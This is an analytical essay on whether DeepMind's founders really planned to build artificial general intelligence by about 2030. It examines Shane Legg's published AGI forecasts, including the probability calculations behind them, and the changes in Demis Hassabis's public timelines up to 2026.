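# DeepMind's twenty-year plan to build artificial general intelligence by about 2030

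## What the founders set out to do in 2010

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the artificial intelligence company DeepMind in London in 2010. Their goal was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In recent years Hassabis has said that they expected the work to take about twenty years and that it is on track, which would put AGI at around 2030. His claim is hard to judge because there is little evidence of what the founders expected in 2010.

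Hassabis was a chess prodigy who wrote the hit video game Theme Park as a teenager and later ran his own games studio. He closed the studio in 2005 and began a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google*, an article for The Economist's magazine 1843, that Hassabis did this because he thought he needed to understand the brain before he could build AGI. He met Legg at the same university in 2009. Legg was a New Zealander whose thesis was titled "Machine Super Intelligence". TIME credits him with coming up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 2002, independently of a physicist who had used it five years before. Suleyman, the third founder, was a childhood friend of Hassabis and a political activist.

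Google bought the company in January 2014, for $600m by Hodson's figure. Suleyman left for another job at Google at the end of 2019, as Hassabis announced in DeepMind's *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019). In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis was chief executive until August 2026, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). He then became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

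### The two-step plan and the route to AGI

The business plan had two steps: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. In a conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026), Hassabis recalled pitching exactly this plan to British venture capitalists in 2010 and confusing them. He used "solve intelligence" to mean building AGI and, ideally, learning what intelligence is along the way. "Everything else" referred mainly to the big open questions in science and medicine.

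That recollection comes sixteen years later, but the wording dates back to at least 2016. Hassabis (2016) used it in a lecture at Oxford that February, and the London Review of Books (2016) attributed it to him in August. At Oxford he also argued that the second step follows from the first. He said climate, disease and the economy are so complicated that even an Einstein might not have time in one life to master one of them and then innovate. If researchers had a truly general learning system, they could apply it to each of these problems.

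Hassabis first publicly described how he meant to build AGI in August 2010, at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. According to Hodson, he told the audience that researchers had been approaching AGI from two wrong directions. Some tried to write down all the rules of thought by hand, but he thought the brain's workings were too subtle for that. Others tried to copy the brain's physical wiring, which he likened to studying a computer's transistors to understand Microsoft Excel. He wanted to build a system that used the brain's methods without copying its hardware.

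Two days before the talk, he said in an interview for The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010) that one missing piece was a good algorithm for getting from perceptions to abstract knowledge, such as what a city is. He and his colleagues were using brain imaging and recordings from single cells to find out how the brain does this, and they planned to implement what they learned in software.

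By the time of the Oxford lecture, the plan was much more specific, and reinforcement learning was at its core. In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error to reach a goal. It observes its surroundings and builds a model of how they behave. It uses the model to predict where each possible action would lead, takes the action that looks best, observes the result, and starts again. Hassabis believed that solving every problem involved in this loop would be enough for human-level intelligence, because animals, including humans, learn this way. Studies of monkeys in the late 1990s had found that dopamine neurons carry out a form of reinforcement learning.

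This is a decent argument that the approach was worth trying, but a weaker one that the approach is enough, since the brain has many other mechanisms that may account for much of its intelligence. The argument also doesn't help estimate how long the engineering would take.

The founders planned to use deep learning, in which neural networks with many layers find patterns in raw data, for perception. Researchers had mostly used reinforcement learning on toy problems, such as finding a path through a small grid, before DeepMind combined it with deep learning. Hassabis expected to need memory, planning and further advances as well.

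He also believed that a thinking machine had to learn from a rich stream of sensory data. People who believe this often build robots, but DeepMind chose games, for practical reasons that Hassabis listed at Oxford. A game supplies as much training data as researchers want, and thousands of agents can play at once. The score shows whether the latest change to the program helped. Because outsiders designed the games, DeepMind's researchers could not unconsciously design tests that suited their own algorithms. Hassabis said that a company with such a distant goal needs nearer milestones to check whether it is heading the right way, and DeepMind had a whole team working on benchmarks.

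The first game was Pong, in which two bats knock a ball back and forth. DeepMind's program, DQN, received only the pixels on the screen, about 20,000 of them, while the game's built-in opponent had direct access to the ball's position. In the conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis said DQN could not win a single point for what felt like six months, though it may have been two. It jerked the bat around and lost 21–0. The founders were paying themselves nothing, and their couple of million dollars was running out. Hassabis began to wonder whether they had started ten, or perhaps twenty, years too early. Then DQN won a point, which could have been luck, then a lot of points, and then whole games.

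The twenty years in that anecdote are a guess at how premature the company was, not the length of the plan. They suggest that he held any timetable loosely at that stage, since a twenty-year project started twenty years too early would have finished in about 2050.

The same program, with the same settings, also learned other Atari games. In Space Invaders it first lost its three lives almost immediately, but after a day of training it played better than any human. DeepMind added search, the last main ingredient, in AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go. A Go player has around 200 possible moves at each turn, so no computer can follow every line of play to the end. AlphaGo used one neural network to pick the few moves worth considering and another to estimate who was winning, so it searched only a tiny part of the tree of possible games. The second network had learned from 30 million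 positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself.

AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016, about a decade earlier than experts had expected. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that DeepMind started AlphaFold straight after the Lee Sedol match. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, a problem most people had thought would take another ten or twenty years to solve. DeepMind solved it by 2020 and later released the predicted structures of about 200 million proteins for free.

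DeepMind did start with games and then move to science, so Hassabis had some grounds for saying at Stanford that the "broad arcs" of the plan went "unbelievably well". But AlphaGo and AlphaFold are each built for one kind of problem, and beating the experts' forecasts for Go and proteins is only indirect evidence about when AGI will arrive. The blog Millicosm's *Book Review* of a recent biography of Hassabis points out that language models, which later came to dominate the field, had never been central to DeepMind's strategy.

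### How old is the twenty-year figure?

In his August 2010 interview with The Kurzweil Library, Hassabis said that anyone trying to reach AGI by emulating the whole brain was "at least 50 years away". He gave no estimate for his own approach. Presumably he thought it would be quicker, but that could mean fifteen, twenty or forty years.

Hassabis gave his Singularity Summit talk partly to get a minute with Peter Thiel, the Silicon Valley investor who funded the conference. Hodson writes that he had spent a year trying to get invited for that reason. Sebastian Mallaby describes the meeting in *The Infinity Machine*, a March 2026 biography that draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that Hassabis knew Thiel was a strong chess player and opened with a remark about the balance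 between the bishop and the knight. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, heard the real pitch there, and put in about $2m for half the company. Hodson gives roughly consistent figures of £1.4m from Thiel out of £2m in all.

Mallaby's account of the pitch mentions time once, when he says that nobody else was crazy enough to back an AI start-up "when the first AI product was clearly more than a decade away". He was describing the state of the field, and a first product is far short of AGI. When Thiel's partners later asked where the product was, Hassabis replied, in Mallaby's paraphrase, that he was working on the biggest invention in human history and they wanted him to name a product. The review on Millicosm and a second *Book review*, on the forum LessWrong, retell the early years from Mallaby's book at some length, and neither mentions a twenty-year plan. The LessWrong review does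 explain why Thiel might not have needed one. It says he was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet, and that by late 2012 he declined to invest more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream.

The twenty-year figure appears in a 2015 WIRED UK profile, which said Hassabis ran DeepMind on a "20-year roadmap". The figure therefore predates the chatbot boom, so he did not choose it to fit the progress of the 2020s. The phrase does not specify when the twenty years began. They would end in November 2030 if counted from DeepMind's official founding date, 15 November 2010, or in 2035 if counted from the profile. A roadmap can also be a research programme that does not promise AGI by its end.

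Statements from 2016 suggest a date later than 2030. At the end of his Oxford lecture that year, Hassabis said that people should start debating the ethics of AI now even though human-level AI was "decades away". (A Guardian profile from the same year uses the phrase "many decades off", but those are the journalist's words, so the lecture is better evidence.) A twenty-year plan begun in 2010 would have had about fourteen years left, which people do not usually call "decades". But he was making a point about ethics in a closing aside, so it would be a mistake to treat his choice of word as a considered forecast.

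Suleyman was more specific. In October 2016, Vanian (2016) reported in Fortune that Suleyman thought AI was still decades from replacing people at work on a large scale, which is a separate question from AGI. That December, at the Disrupt London technology conference, he said general AI could be about 20 years away, according to Android Authority's *DeepMind CEO* (2016), whose headline mistakenly calls him CEO, which was Hassabis's job. Taken literally, that estimate moved the expected date to about 2036 and left AGI as far off as it had supposedly been when the company began.

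But Suleyman told his audience not to take the 20-year figure literally. He explained that when people at DeepMind talked about 20 years or decades, they meant that AGI was "so far out, we can't really measure it". Of the early statements, this one is the hardest to reconcile with holding the founders to a date or crediting them with one. If all three founders used the number this way in 2010, it meant "a long time", and later progress can't be judged ahead of or behind schedule.

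At the end of 2019, about halfway through a plan running from 2010 to 2030, Hassabis published a review of DeepMind's first decade, in which he also announced Suleyman's departure. He wrote of a "long-term mission", of building a leadership team for the company's second decade, and of there being "a long way left to go". He gave no date for AGI, though the review would have been a natural place to mention one. The omission proves little, because companies have good reasons to keep target dates out of blog posts.

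DeepMind seems never to have published a dated plan from its founding. The records from 2010 show that Hassabis was aiming for AGI and meant to reach it with algorithms inspired by the brain. The "20-year roadmap" shows that the 20-year figure was in circulation by 2015. Hassabis has since said that the founders already shared it in 2010, which may well be true, but the claim rests on his memory. The best contemporary support comes from Legg, who was publishing his own dated forecasts around the time of the founding.

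## How Shane Legg arrived at 2028

Hassabis credited Legg with predicting in 2010 that AGI would take 20 years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. The interview was *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, which the podcast 20VC published in April 2026. In an unofficial transcript on the website Versolexis, he adds that he and Legg reached the figure by "extrapolation of compute and algorithmic progress", and that Legg's old blog posts are still online for people to check.

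The most detailed of these posts is *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, which Legg wrote in December 2009, almost a year before DeepMind's official founding date, while working at University College London under the neuroscientist Peter Dayan. It doesn't mention a twenty-year figure or a company. Legg was forecasting when someone would build AGI, so the forecast could come true even if DeepMind failed.

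### Fast computers and hints from the brain

Legg started with hardware. He plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years, measured in operations per second on LINPACK, a benchmark that times a machine solving a large set of linear equations. Speed had grown exponentially, even though people had told him in 1990, and again in 2000, that this couldn't last another decade. He predicted that exponential growth would continue for one more decade, bringing speeds to about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020, and that machines would approach 10²⁰ before 2030 even if growth slowed a bit.

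Legg concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back any longer and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Faster machines would help with that too, since they make it easier to search for algorithms and allow the ones found to be less efficient. But Legg did not estimate how much computing power AGI would need. He illustrated the size of 10²⁰ by comparing it with the number of neurons in all human brains combined and the number of grains of sand on all the world's beaches, but these comparisons don't show that it would be enough for AGI.

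Legg looked for the algorithms in the brain, where he thought neuroscientists were uncovering "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". The best-understood part was reinforcement learning. The brain seemed to use a version called temporal-difference learning, in which the learner keeps a running prediction of future reward and corrects it whenever the next prediction differs. It also seemed to switch between planning with a model of the world and acting on habit. Legg treated each finding as a hint about what a working design could include. When he asked leading researchers whether they would understand the brain's reinforcement learning within ten years, they said they already had a pretty good idea.

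Legg called the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, "the really tough nut to crack". He couldn't tell how much real progress neuroscientists were making on it, and he doubted that their work would help AGI designers within five years. He guessed that machine learning would succeed before neuroscience did. He thought that within the next ten years, deep belief networks (an early kind of deep learning) and several related methods would produce models good enough to do the cortex's job inside an AGI.

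The argument depends mostly on this guess, which has little support. The software of the day was also a long way from AGI. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) summarises a talk that October in which Legg's example of a general learning algorithm was one that could learn noughts and crosses, simple mazes and Pac-Man. He still expected many groups to be working on brain-like AGI designs by the early 2020s, and the promising ones to get time on the supercomputers of that time.

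The neuroscience doesn't explain the date, however. Legg wrote in the 2009 post that he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025 for the past ten years, and a year of learning about the brain did not change that date. In an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he said he had formed the belief around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book persuaded him that computing power and the world's data would both grow exponentially for decades. This growth would make it increasingly worthwhile to find algorithms that could use it all, and better algorithms would attract more investment in computers and data. He expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually make AGI possible.

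That is a good description of how language models came about, but it is a recollection from after they had succeeded. The 2009 post doesn't mention the growth of data.

### The forecasts

Legg revisited his prediction at the end of each year, and he stated it in several forms.

| Date | Forecast for human-level AGI |
|---|---|
| December 2009 | Mode (single likeliest year) about 2025; mean (probability-weighted average) 2028; 90% range 2018 to 2036 |
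| 2011, in a written Q&A on AI risk | 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050, if no global catastrophe halts progress |
| 31 December 2011 | Log-normal distribution with mode 2025 and mean 2028, if nothing "crazy" happens, such as a nuclear war |
| October 2023 | 50% chance by 2028 |

In the last post he also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. In 2023 he told Patel that he saw no big obstacles. He thought, though, that language models would need a new architecture to remember specific events the way people do, and powerful search to be truly creative. He said he wouldn't be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2028. He has since given the same 50 percent odds for "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically can, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

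The forecast of 31 December 2011 is the most useful one, because it fixes a whole probability curve. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The waiting time itself can't be negative and has a long tail of late dates. Two numbers, μ and σ², determine the curve, and the mode and mean are enough to find them. Counting from the start of 2012, the mode is 13 years away and the mean 16:

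- mode: exp(μ − σ²) = 13
- mean: exp(μ + σ²/2) = 16

Dividing the second equation by the first gives exp(3σ²/2) = 16/13, so σ² = (2/3) ln(16/13) ≈ 0.138 and μ ≈ 2.70. The median, when the chance reaches 50%, is exp(μ), or about 14.9 years, which falls near the end of 2026.

Legg's forecast implies about a 74% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. That made 2030 a fairly safe date rather than his best guess, and a company on track for 2030 is a few years behind the middle of his forecast.

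The chance also changes as years go by without AGI. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, half of the original probability has been ruled out, and the chance that it arrives by the end of 2030 drops to about 48%. Adjusting the 2011 curve in the same way for the fact that AGI had not arrived by October 2023 puts the 50% point in late 2028, almost exactly what Legg told Patel in 2023. His two statements therefore agree better than they first appear to, though he may simply have been repeating a familiar year.

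These figures depend on how one reads Legg. If "2025" and "2028" mean the middle of those years, the median moves to about 2027.4, though the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 only falls to 72%. Using his answers in the Q&A earlier the same year makes a much bigger difference. There he put the 90% point at 2050, whereas the log-normal curve reaches it in about 2036. A log-normal curve fitted to his three Q&A answers is nearly twice as wide. It gives about a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, which drops to about 25% if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026. That December, Legg described his prediction as unchanged, so he probably didn't see the two versions as conflicting. Someone relying on his forecast today has to choose between 48% and 25%, and he wrote nothing that settles which is right.

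### How the nearer predictions turned out

Supercomputers reached 10¹⁸ operations a second about two years late. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first to do so on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers by LINPACK speed, in June 2022. Its manufacturer, HPE (2025), counted eight consecutive first places for its machines up to November 2025, which puts the first of them on the same June 2022 list. China keeps several machines of this class off the list (insideHPC's *TOP500*, 2025), so the true date may be a little earlier.

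Progress towards 10²⁰ has been much slower. In November 2026 the fastest supercomputer was LineShine, in Shenzhen, at 2.198 × 10¹⁸, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The record has roughly doubled in four and a half years and would have to rise another 45-fold to reach the target. All 500 machines on the list together total 19.57 × 10¹⁸, about a fifth of the target, according to 翁 (2026), *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*. This prediction will almost certainly fail on the measure Legg chose.

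LINPACK is no longer a good measure of the computing available for AI, though. New hardware now goes mostly to AI data centres, as Shilov (2026) describes in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, and few of these appear on the list. The Chinese report cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing power equals more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic used to train neural networks, whereas LINPACK requires high precision. At that rate, 100,000 H100s reach 10²⁰ operations a second. The largest AI clusters are bigger than that, so the hardware arrived early for the purpose Legg had in mind.

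Legg expected a proto-AGI within eight years of the post, by the end of 2019, but it was late. He described a system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, all essentially learnt rather than programmed in, that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019, researchers had built systems that learnt each of these abilities separately, but nobody had combined them in one system.

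The usual candidate is Gato, which DeepMind published in May 2022, about two and a half years after the deadline. Gato was a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It matched most of the description, but it did not process sound, and DeepMind generally had to train it further on examples before it could do a new task, so on a strict reading the prediction took even longer to come true. In Legg's defence, hardly anyone was trying to build such a system in 2019, and a determined team might have built something close to it.

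His guess about the cortex is harder to judge. In 2017, within his ten years, Google researchers published the transformer, a powerful general method for learning from sequences and the neural-network design behind today's language models. He was right that the advance would come from machine learning before neuroscience, but he expected it from a different branch of machine learning. The transformer came out of work on machine translation and wasn't among the methods he listed.

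Legg got the direction right on all three and was two or three years too early on the two that have clear dates. If AGI is late by as much, the middle of his forecast moves from about 2027 to about 2029 or 2030. Two misses are too few to tell whether the delay would stay at two or three years or be longer for a more distant goal.

### Was he too confident?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, objected in the first comment under the 2009 post that Legg's forecast was too narrow. He doubted that other people of similar ability and knowledge would all choose dates so close together. If they wouldn't, Shulman argued, Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed before he could be 90% sure of an 18-year window.

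Legg answered that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about AGI design and also thought about exponential growth in computing. The ones he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias". Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience, who disagreed very strongly, especially with the 90% figure. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right," and added that Tenenbaum approached the subject from cognitive science. Legg thought that field was unlikely to help AGI much, though he conceded that he hadn't had much exposure to it.

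Shulman made the stronger argument. Legg counted only people who already shared his premises as relevant experts, and he dismissed a critic's whole field after reading a few papers from it. But Shulman's objection concerns the width of Legg's range much more than its centre. In the Q&A, Legg gave 2050 as his 90% point, which looks like the kind of forecast Shulman was asking for.

A survey from earlier in 2009 shows how unusual Legg's confidence was. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for AGI researchers held that March. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reports in *AGI-09 Survey* that the median participant gave AI a 10% chance of passing a Turing test (conversing well enough to pass as human) by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Those dates spread 80% of the probability over 55 years,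 three times as long as the span in which Legg put 90%. Legg was also more optimistic than the participants, who AI Impacts thinks were probably more optimistic than most experts, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to attend such a conference.

The participants also disagreed with Legg about what would drive progress. Most thought that even $100 billion a year in funding would bring AGI only slightly closer, and several feared it would slow research, according to Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel's magazine summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). Many expected AGI to come from theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Legg was counting on growth in computing, and developments since then have supported his view.

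Expert forecasts have moved closer to Legg's but are still later. Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, the month of Legg's interview with Patel. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, which is a stricter standard than Legg's. The date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey one year before.

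Forecasts of about twenty years also deserve distrust for a more general reason. Nobody can check them soon, but they are near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested whether predictions cluster at this distance, using 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. They found that 21 of 62 predictions by experts (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

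That last conclusion was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column. It recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert, and some people were in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post of the same title. The clustering remained when Armstrong redid the count for Grace's post, with 36% of all predictions falling 10 to 25 years ahead. Among AGI researchers, Legg's own group, the share was 54%.

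Legg's 2009 forecast, with a mean 18 years off, is typical of that cluster. But unlike people whose AGI is always twenty years away, he didn't keep moving the date. He settled on 2025 when it was about 25 years off, began quoting an average of 2028 when he worked out his probabilities more carefully, and was still giving 2028 in 2023, when it was five years away. Armstrong and Sotala also recommended that forecasters make interim predictions that others can check, because people judge badly without feedback. Legg had been publishing such predictions since at least 2009, and they are the best reason to take his date more seriously than most of the other 94.

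## Hassabis's "on track" statements and the dates they imply

Legg named a year and kept to it, while Hassabis usually gives a range. Since at least 2024, Hassabis has also said that the twenty-year plan is on track. He means that his current forecast agrees with the one he remembers from 2010, since DeepMind seems to have published no dated milestones on the way to AGI that it could have met. Converting both forecasts to calendar years shows how closely they agree.

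| What he said | Years it implies | Does 2030 fall inside? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023: "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | About 2026 to 2033 | Yes |
| February 2024: on track; AGI-like systems within a decade wouldn't surprise him | Up to 2034 | Yes |
| March 2025: five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Yes, at the early end |
| June 2025, to WIRED: "dead on track"; about a 50% chance in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Yes, at the early end |
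| July 2025: about a 50% chance by 2030 | Even odds by 2030 | Yes |
| About August 2025: five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Yes, at the early end |
| February 2026, India AI Impact Summit: a longer window than three to five years | Probably past early 2031 | Unclear |
| April 2026, on 20VC: on track; a "very good chance" within five years | Up to spring 2031 | Yes |
| May 2026: 2030 plus or minus a year, with 2029 possible | 2029 to 2031 | Yes |
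| June 2026, at Stanford: three to five years, give or take one | 2028 to 2032 | Yes |
| October 2026, to the Wall Street Journal: two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | No |

The entries for February 2024, July 2025 and April 2026 are the most reliable, because transcripts of those interviews are public. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) and a Chinese report, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026), give the same numbers for the Wall Street Journal forecast. The Indian entry is the least reliable. Kanchwala mentions that Hassabis gave longer windows in India and at Davos, but includes no figures for either.

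Nearly every range includes 2030, but most are so wide that this means little. In Patel's February 2024 interview, *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis declined to give specific numbers because there were too many unknowns. He then said that DeepMind was on track, which he found "kind of amazing" because the joke about twenty-year projects is that they are always twenty years away. He also said he wouldn't be surprised by AGI-like systems within the next decade, a period that ends in 2034, four years after the plan does.

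His 2025 statements allowed for even later dates. At a London briefing that March, he said he expected the first forms of AGI in five to ten years, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade*. Three months later he told WIRED that the company was "dead on track" and gave the same range, as Burleigh (2025) reported in *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*. Someone who expected AGI in 2034 could honestly have said all of this, so in these two years "on track" meant little more than that 2030 was still possible.

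### What 50% in five to ten years means

In the WIRED interview, he also estimated about a 50% chance of AGI in the next five to ten years. That estimate covers the whole range, so it doesn't imply even odds for 2030.

If he meant a 50% chance that AGI arrives within the ten years, the median date is mid-2035. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 depends on how that 50% is spread over the decade. If the yearly chance stays the same until AGI arrives, the chance by the end of 2030 is about 32%.

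He may instead have meant a 50% chance that AGI arrives inside the window, between mid-2030 and mid-2035, plus some chance that it comes sooner. Call that extra chance x, in percentage points. Spread evenly, 50% over five years is 10 points a year, so the total reaches 50% at

2035.5 − x/10

If x is 10, the median is mid-2034, and if x is 25, it is the start of 2033. The median falls in mid-2030 only if x is 50, but then he would have been certain that AGI would arrive by mid-2035, which nothing he said suggests.

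The kindest reading is that he was unsure when the chance of AGI would reach 50% and put that date between 2030 and 2035, with 2030 the earliest he would accept. Yet a month later he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, that the chance was about 50% by 2030. Around August he again said "five to 10 years", according to PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims*.

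These forecasts are probably rough impressions that Hassabis words differently from one interview to the next, rather than signs that he changed his mind twice in one summer. He probably uses 2030 when he wants a round date. Burleigh quotes him telling WIRED that, if all went well, people would begin to "colonize the galaxy" in 2030, the start of the window he had given for AGI. Differences of two or three years between his forecasts are therefore weak evidence of anything.

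### Has the estimate changed since 2010?

On 20VC in April 2026, the host asked Hassabis whether AGI was closer than he had expected and whether his view had changed. He answered "Not really", then told the story of Legg's predictions and the twenty-year timeline.

The latest date Hassabis allowed for was 2033 in May 2023, 2034 in February 2024 and 2035 in 2025, so it stayed about ten years away, as in the joke he told Patel, where the figure is twenty. It then moved earlier, to 2031 in April 2026 and late 2029 in October, a shift of about six years in fourteen months.

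The far end of a range is the vaguest part of any forecast, so the midpoint is a fairer test. The midpoint was late 2032 for the March 2025 forecast, mid-2030 for the one he gave at Stanford in June 2026, and spring 2029 for the one in October. This is a smaller shift, of about three and a half years, but still too large to fit his claim of "not really". He also contradicted that claim later when, according to Kanchwala's report, he told the Wall Street Journal, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

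His April answer fits better with his July 2025 forecast of a 50% chance within five years. He told Fridman that 50% was "a good chance", so the "very good chance" within five years that he gave nine months later may have been only slightly higher. Judging by these two statements alone, his estimate hardly changed, but they were made less than a year apart and the claim covers sixteen years. For the period between 2010 and 2023, there is the 2016 remark at Oxford that human-level AI was decades away, which is evidence against the claim.

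Hassabis could more accurately claim that since 2023 his best guess has stayed within about three years of 2030, at first later and now earlier. That is quite steady for a forecast of this kind, and much steadier than a range of five to ten years would suggest. It doesn't show that he held the same view in 2010.

"On track" is also an odd description given the October forecast. Two to three years from then is late 2028 to late 2029, eighteen or nineteen years after DeepMind's founding. If the forecast is right, the twenty-year plan is running a year or two early, and AGI would arrive close to Legg's average of 2028.

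### On time by another route

Whether AGI arrives around 2030 is a separate question from whether DeepMind's plan for building it was right. The founders' plan centred on agents that learned by acting, first in games, but most of the recent progress has come from language models that learn to predict text from the internet.

Hassabis admits that he didn't foresee how far these models would go. He told Patel that their progress had surprised almost everyone, including the people who first proposed that larger models would keep improving. In 2010 he had said that an algorithm for getting from perceptions to abstract concepts was missing. He told Patel that about five years before their conversation he would still have said this step might need a breakthrough, "maybe more like how the brain works". Large models turned out to learn concepts without one, at least implicitly.

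He had also expected that a system would need sensory experience to connect words to the things they stand for. Models trained almost entirely on text did this better than he had thought possible. He guessed that people who rate the models' answers during training pass on some of their own experience of the world, or that language contains more information about the world than linguists believed.

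Hassabis told Fridman he was surprised that Veo, DeepMind's video generator, seems to have learned a good deal of physics from videos alone. Five or ten years earlier, he said, he would have thought that a system had to act in the world, or in a simulation of it, to learn that a glass pushed off a table may shatter. This surprise is more fundamental because it concerns his reason for starting with games.

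So the founders were wrong about what the first general systems would learn from, but they were right to bet on systems that learn rather than on hand-written rules, and Hassabis can fairly claim some credit for that. He told Patel that nobody at DeepMind could have predicted "every twist and turn", but that the general direction was correct. He thought a system could in theory reach AGI from nothing, as DeepMind's program AlphaZero had learned chess and Go without studying human games, but that starting from everything people have already put on the web would be by far the quickest way. He expected the final system to be a large model with planning and search on top.

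This bet has held up well. From late 2024, AI companies used reinforcement learning to train language models to work through a problem step by step before answering, and the models' answers improve when they spend longer on these steps. DeepMind's original method thus returned as a second stage of training, after the training on text that its plan had left out. It is less clear whether the two stages are enough for AGI. Hassabis told Fridman in July 2025 that it was about 50/50 whether AGI needed further breakthroughs or only larger versions of existing methods, and that DeepMind split its resources roughly in half between the two. Breakthroughs can't be scheduled, which is a good reason for the late dates in his 2025 ranges.

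If AGI does arrive around 2030, it will be better evidence for Legg's reasoning than for DeepMind's original research programme, because Legg's forecast relied on growth in computing, not on any particular algorithm. Hassabis told Patel that Legg had always thought in terms of "compute curves" and a rough comparison with the brain, and that the largest models now had about the right order of magnitude of connections. The second claim was generous, since the human brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses, while the largest models of early 2024 probably had one or two trillion adjustable connections, about a hundredth as many.

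### The race and the CERN alternative

The success of chatbots also started a commercial race that Hassabis says he did not foresee, and the race changed what DeepMind did. In the early years, Hassabis refused to name a product for impatient investors. In May 2023, a month after Google announced the merger of its two AI laboratories, he said the priority was to build AI into more products, as Bove (2023) reported in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*.

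At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Hassabis told Axios (2025) that the more AI development becomes a race, the harder it is to keep the technology safe. He added that rules only work if most countries agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder to reach. The United States and the United Kingdom had just refused to sign the summit's statement.

Hassabis would have preferred to develop AGI through a research project like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where many countries share the cost and scientists work together. Researchers could then have moved slowly and studied each step. He thinks this might have taken about ten years longer.

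The ten years are a guess, but a plausible one. CERN's Large Hadron Collider took almost fourteen years from approval to first beam, and governments would probably have been slow to pay for AI data centres on the scale that companies now build them. If Hassabis is right, his preferred route would have led to AGI in about 2040, ten years later than planned. So if the plan is on time, that is partly because of a race he regrets.

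That counts against the claim that the founders foresaw the date but doesn't refute it, since Legg says he always expected progress in AI to attract more investment.

### Can a founder judge his own company?

Hassabis has obvious reasons to say that AGI is near and that DeepMind is on schedule, since such statements attract investors and persuade researchers to join or stay. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* describes building AGI as his life's goal and notes that it takes computing power that only a few companies have. Google is one of them, so he also has to keep persuading his employer that the goal is worth the cost.

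In August 2026, on the day Google announced that he was stepping down as chief executive, Hassabis wrote to staff that AGI was close at hand. Nolan reported that the flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late. Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Gemini, had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, had gone to Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news. Hassabis may well have believed his forecast, but it also served the company's interests, so he would have had good reason to write it either way.

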